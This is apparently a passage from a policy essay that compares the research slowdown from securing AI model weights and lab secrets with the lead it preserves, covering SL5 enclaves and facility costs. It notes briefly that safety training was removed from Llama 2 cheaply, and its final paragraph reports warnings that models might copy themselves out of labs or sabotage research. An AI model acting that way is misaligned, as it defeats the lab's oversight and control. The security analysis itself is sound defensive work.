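With a six-month lead, protecting weights easily saves more months of lead than it loses in research, while protecting secrets loses slightly more than it saves. With a two-month lead, protecting weights still saves more than it loses, but by a much smaller margin, and protecting secrets loses more than three times what it saves. A shorter catch-up time reduces how much lead a thief can take, but it doesn't reduce the research lost to security friction, which depends on how strict the rules are and how long they last.

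Small changes in the assumptions would reverse the result for secrets at six months. Protection would be worthwhile if the slowdown were 8% rather than 10%, or if a theft cut the lead by 2.5 months rather than two. The kind of theft also matters. In the earlier example of a spy who reported every month, the rival's lag in methods fell from six months to one for as long as the spy stayed. If even half of that five-month gain carried over to the rival's models, the benefit of stopping the spy would slightly outweigh the friction.

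No such adjustment helps when the lab's lead is only two months, because a theft of secrets would have to erase 2.4 months of lead to justify a 10% slowdown.

The result for weights is safer, but it depends on the security measure slowing research only slightly. With a six-month lead, the lab could accept a slowdown of up to 12.5% for the same protection. With a two-month lead, the limit is about 4%. It is even lower if the time needed to steal a model doesn't shrink along with the lead. If a theft always takes a month, it erases only one month of a two-month lead, and the measure saves 0.3 months of lead while losing 0.24 months of research.

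A 2% slowdown may be about right for WSL3 or WSL4, but level 5 could slow research more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the labs. Under the draft, the weights stay in sealed parts of the network called weight enclaves, where only code that the lab has tested and signed can run. Each enclave is in a single building, and anything too large for its narrow outgoing connection has to leave on encrypted disks.

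Researchers who never need the weights could work elsewhere in the network. But training, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) all need the weights, so they would have to happen in the part of the network that holds them. Interpretability is partly safety research, so the rules would slow some of the work that the lead is meant to allow. Thiergart and colleagues also think that training one model across several distant sites might become impossible. For a lab that relies on multi-site training, the slowdown could be well above 12.5%.

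The table treats the two thefts separately, although a thief might manage both. On these figures the two losses add up to seven months, more than the lab's whole lead. If the thefts are independent and the joint loss is capped at six months, protecting weights saves about 1.2 months rather than 1.5, and adding protection for secrets then saves 0.9 months rather than 1.0. The months of lead saved still exceed the months of research lost for weights but not for secrets.

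A lab can adopt some protections for its secrets without adopting all of them. Suppose the low-friction measures at ISL2 lower the probability of theft from 90% to 75% and slow research by 0.5%. With a six-month lead, they save 0.3 months of lead and delay research by 0.06 months. With a two-month lead, they save 0.1 months, which still exceeds the delay. The stricter measures, which lower the probability from 75% to 40%, cause nearly all the slowdown, and on their own they delay research by more than the lead they save. So a lab should compare lead saved with research lost for each measure separately, starting with those that save the most lead for the least slowdown.

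### Why a more valuable month doesn't justify more friction

People who think that a lead of a few months could be decisive often conclude that labs should accept much more disruption for the sake of security. This doesn't follow directly. Let V be the value of a month of lead and C the money that the measure costs. The measure is worth buying if

V × [(p₀ − p₁) × m − s × T] > C

V multiplies both the lead saved and the lead lost. If the part in square brackets is positive, a higher V justifies spending more money. If it is negative, a higher V makes the measure a worse idea, because the months the lab gives up are worth more.

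In the example with a six-month lead, protecting weights gains 1.26 months overall. The lab should pay up to $1.26 billion for that protection if a month is worth $1 billion, and up to $126 billion if a month is worth $100 billion. Protecting secrets loses 0.2 months, worth $200 million in the first case and $20 billion in the second, before the cost of any guards or equipment.

Those who expect decisive leads have a better argument about m, the loss from a theft. In the earlier example, a lab had a progress multiplier of 10. Over three months, the theft of its model reduced its lead by 27 months of ordinary progress if the thief had enough chips to match that multiplier, and by nine months if the thief could reach only 4. A 2% slowdown over the same period sets the lab back 0.6 months of ordinary progress. Protecting weights would be worth that slowdown if it lowered the probability of theft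 by a little over two percentage points in the first case and by about seven in the second.

The case for protecting secrets is much weaker in that example. A single theft of all the lab's methods set it back by three months of ordinary progress, because the thief could not use them until it trained its next model. At a multiplier of 10, a 10% slowdown also loses three months, so protection would break even only if theft were certain without it and impossible with it. The example understates the value of protecting secrets, since a spy who stayed for the thief's next training run would do more damage. Even so, the decisive-lead argument gives much more support for accepting friction to protect a model that speeds up research than to protect the methods behind it.

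The slowdown from protecting secrets may also fall as AI takes over more of the research. Dean expected automation to let labs cut the number of people who know recent secrets from thousands to about 100. If AI systems do most of the work inside the lab's own network, keeping the remaining staff in separate compartments delays fewer projects. With a 3% slowdown instead of 10%, protecting secrets in the first example would delay research by 0.36 months and save one month of lead.

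### When safety work needs a minimum lead

Comparing averages makes sense if every month of lead is equally useful. It can mislead if safety work needs a certain amount of time and is of little use half-finished, as in Bostrom's example of a lab that needs six months to build controls for a finished system.

Suppose the lab with the six-month lead has only its secrets at risk. If it does nothing to protect them, it has a 10% chance of keeping all six months and a 90% chance of dropping to four, for an average of 4.2 months. If it protects them, friction shortens its lead by 1.2 months whatever happens. It then has a 60% chance of a 4.8-month lead and a 40% chance of a 2.8-month lead, for an average of 4.0 months.

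If the safety work needs 4.5 months, protecting secrets raises the chance of having enough time from 10% to 60%, although it lowers the average lead. But this result depends heavily on how many months the safety work needs.

| Lead that the safety work needs | Chance of having it without protection | Chance with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 100% | 100% |
| 3.5 months | 100% | 60% |
| 4.5 months | 10% | 60% |
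| 5.5 months | 10% | None |

Protecting secrets helps only if the safety work needs between 4 and 4.8 months. If it needs less, the lab would have had enough time even after a theft, and security friction puts that at risk. If it needs more, the friction alone uses up too much of the lead. To know whether protection would help, a lab would have to predict how long its safety work will take to within about three and a half weeks, which nobody can currently do.

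The benefit of protecting weights depends less on how much time is required. Under the same assumptions, if only the weights are at risk, protecting them raises the chance of having enough time from 50% to 80% for any requirement between one month and about 5.8 months.

### A thief who overtakes

The example assumes that a thief can at most catch up with the lab. A thief with more computing power than the lab could use the lab's methods to overtake it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods multiply effective computing power by about three each year, and that training runs use about five times more computing power each year. Together, these increase the effective computing power of training runs about 15-fold each year, so doubling computing power is worth about three months of progress.

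Suppose a rival has twice the lab's computing power but is six months behind because its methods are worse. If the rival stole all of the lab's methods and could use them immediately, it would end up about three months ahead, so the lab would lose about nine months of lead. Lowering the probability of that theft from 90% to 40% would save 4.5 months on average, which easily justifies a 10% slowdown.

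This is a reason for a lab to guard its methods from richer competitors. It applies much less to Chinese labs now, since they have far less computing power than the leading American labs. According to *AI Security Priorities*, stolen weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. When leads last months, a theft could erase years only if the thief then pulled ahead, or if "years" meant years of research at an ordinary pace, which a faster lab does in a few months.

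### When every lab adopts the same controls

Security friction reduces a lab's lead over every rival, whereas a theft reduces it mainly over the thief. A lab that is two months ahead of another American lab and six months ahead of a Chinese one would lose 1.2 months of both leads by protecting its secrets as in the example. It would gain back an average of one month against the Chinese lab and nothing against the American one, so its lead over the American lab would be only 0.8 months. Nevo makes the same complaint about money, saying that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if the other leading companies don't follow.

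If all the American labs adopted the same rules, none of them would lose ground to the others. Shared rules would also stop a thief from simply going to the least secure lab. Suppose two labs have mostly the same secrets, and a foreign thief has a 90% chance of success at each, independently. The thief then has a 99% chance of getting the secrets from at least one of them. If one lab lowers its own risk to 40%, that chance only drops to 94%. If both do, it drops to 64%. If a theft shortens the country's lead by two months, one lab acting alone saves an expected 0.1 months of lead, and the two together save 0.7.

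But the Chinese lab doesn't slow down, so both American labs still lose 1.2 months to it. Joint adoption therefore makes strict protection for secrets fairer to the labs, but it still isn't worthwhile for the country unless a theft would lose more than about 3.4 months. Joint protection of weights does much better. If the two labs also have equally good models, the same calculation gives 1.95 months saved and 0.24 lost.

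Arnold, a political scientist, wants the US government to treat spending on AI security as a joint investment with the labs, and thinks this would strengthen them financially (*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, 2025). A government can pay for a lab's guards and buildings, but it can't give back a month of research. It could reduce the friction that security adds to research by paying for better tools, as Brundage suggests.

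### Measures that take years to build

A lab can write a rule about USB drives in a day, but building a shielded data centre takes longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a coordinated effort could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Estimates for level 5 vary, partly because they measure different things.

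| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | The research and development that level 5 requires | As long as five years |
| Nevo | A national programme to make level 5 possible | Two to three years |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Making level 5 available, then switching it on | By 2028 or 2029, then up to six months |
| Dean | From WSL3 to WSL5, with top-priority government help | About 12 months |

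Dean also expected secrets to take another three to six months, mostly with the help of AI that was better than people at surveillance.

All of these times are longer than the measured lags between rivals, so none of this work can protect today's models before rivals match them. If a secure data centre takes three years to build and rivals are seven months behind, they will have matched today's best model more than two years before the building opens. The data centre can only protect the models the lab expects to have by then, so a short catch-up time today is little help in deciding whether to start building.

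Building the protections early costs mostly money. Nevo recommends that the United States create the option of level 5 without necessarily using it, and argues that having the option does not by itself slow AI progress. Research slows when a lab switches the protections on. A lab can therefore spend the money now and put off the loss of research speed until it has a model that needs the protection. A month lost this year may also matter little in 2029 if rivals follow at much the same distance anyway, so it is better to avoid losing that time early.

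Nevo exaggerates slightly, because preparation takes engineers as well as money. Thiergart and colleagues say labs have to work with chip companies during chip design, because security features take years to develop and nobody can add them afterwards. Screening staff also takes time, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can do it well enough without the government's help. Some of the people who do this work would otherwise be speeding up research.

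The financial cost is easier to compare with the lead saved. Suppose a secure facility costs $30 billion, and the lab thinks there is a 50% chance it will need one, in which case the facility would save three months of lead on average. The expected saving is 1.5 months, so the lab would be paying $20 billion per month of lead. A company might not pay that for a commercial head start, but a government that considers the lead decisive might. Nevo wants the government to begin with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. These would cost much less, would show which parts of the design work, and could house a model found to be dangerous only after training.

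Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name three things that a lab should consider starting early if it might need ISL3 or above within several years: secure buildings, programmes for screening and monitoring staff, and checks on suppliers. Most of this would protect weights as well as secrets. But the lab has to decide years in advance whether it wants its buildings to help prevent theft of its methods as well as its weights. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on an American standard for rooms that hold classified information, and which parts apply depends partly on that decision. A lab that plans only for weights could later find its offices unsuitable for protecting secrets at level 5.

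The six months allowed for switching on level 5 security is about as long as the American lead over China. If a lab finished a model before giving the order, rivals could have an equal one by the time the protections were working. The lab would have to give the order during training, or earlier, based on a forecast of what the model would be able to do.

### Harm that months don't measure

The test counts only lost lead, but a theft can do other damage. Ladish's research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars. Someone who stole a more capable model could do the same, and would not face the lawsuits or lost customers that discourage companies from releasing a dangerous product.

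A lab can add this harm to the test by expressing it in months of lead. Let h be the number of months it would give up to prevent the misuse that follows a theft. The measure then pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × (m + h) > s × T

In the example with a six-month lead, protecting secrets passes the test if h is more than 0.4 months, or about 12 days. That threshold is easy to meet if the secret would let a small group make a dangerous model, but most secrets wouldn't, because the thief would still need to train or adapt a model. Misuse is therefore a stronger reason to protect weights than secrets, though protecting weights already passes the test without it. For a lab whose lead is so short that protection saves almost no months of lead, misuse may be the main reason to protect weights.

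The value of a month of lead matters for misuse, though not for the race. A lab that thinks each month is decisive will give up fewer months to prevent the same harm, so its h will be smaller. Someone who thinks the race matters little will have a larger h and may reasonably accept much more friction.

The same controls also make sabotage harder. Arnold cites a 2025 report describing attacks that cost less than $20,000 and could paralyse a data centre. Thiergart and colleagues warn that models themselves might try to copy themselves out of the lab or interfere with its research, and they say the defences against this overlap substantially with those against foreign states. A lab that has already accepted the friction of stopping thieves therefore gets some protection against sabotage and against its own models with little added friction.
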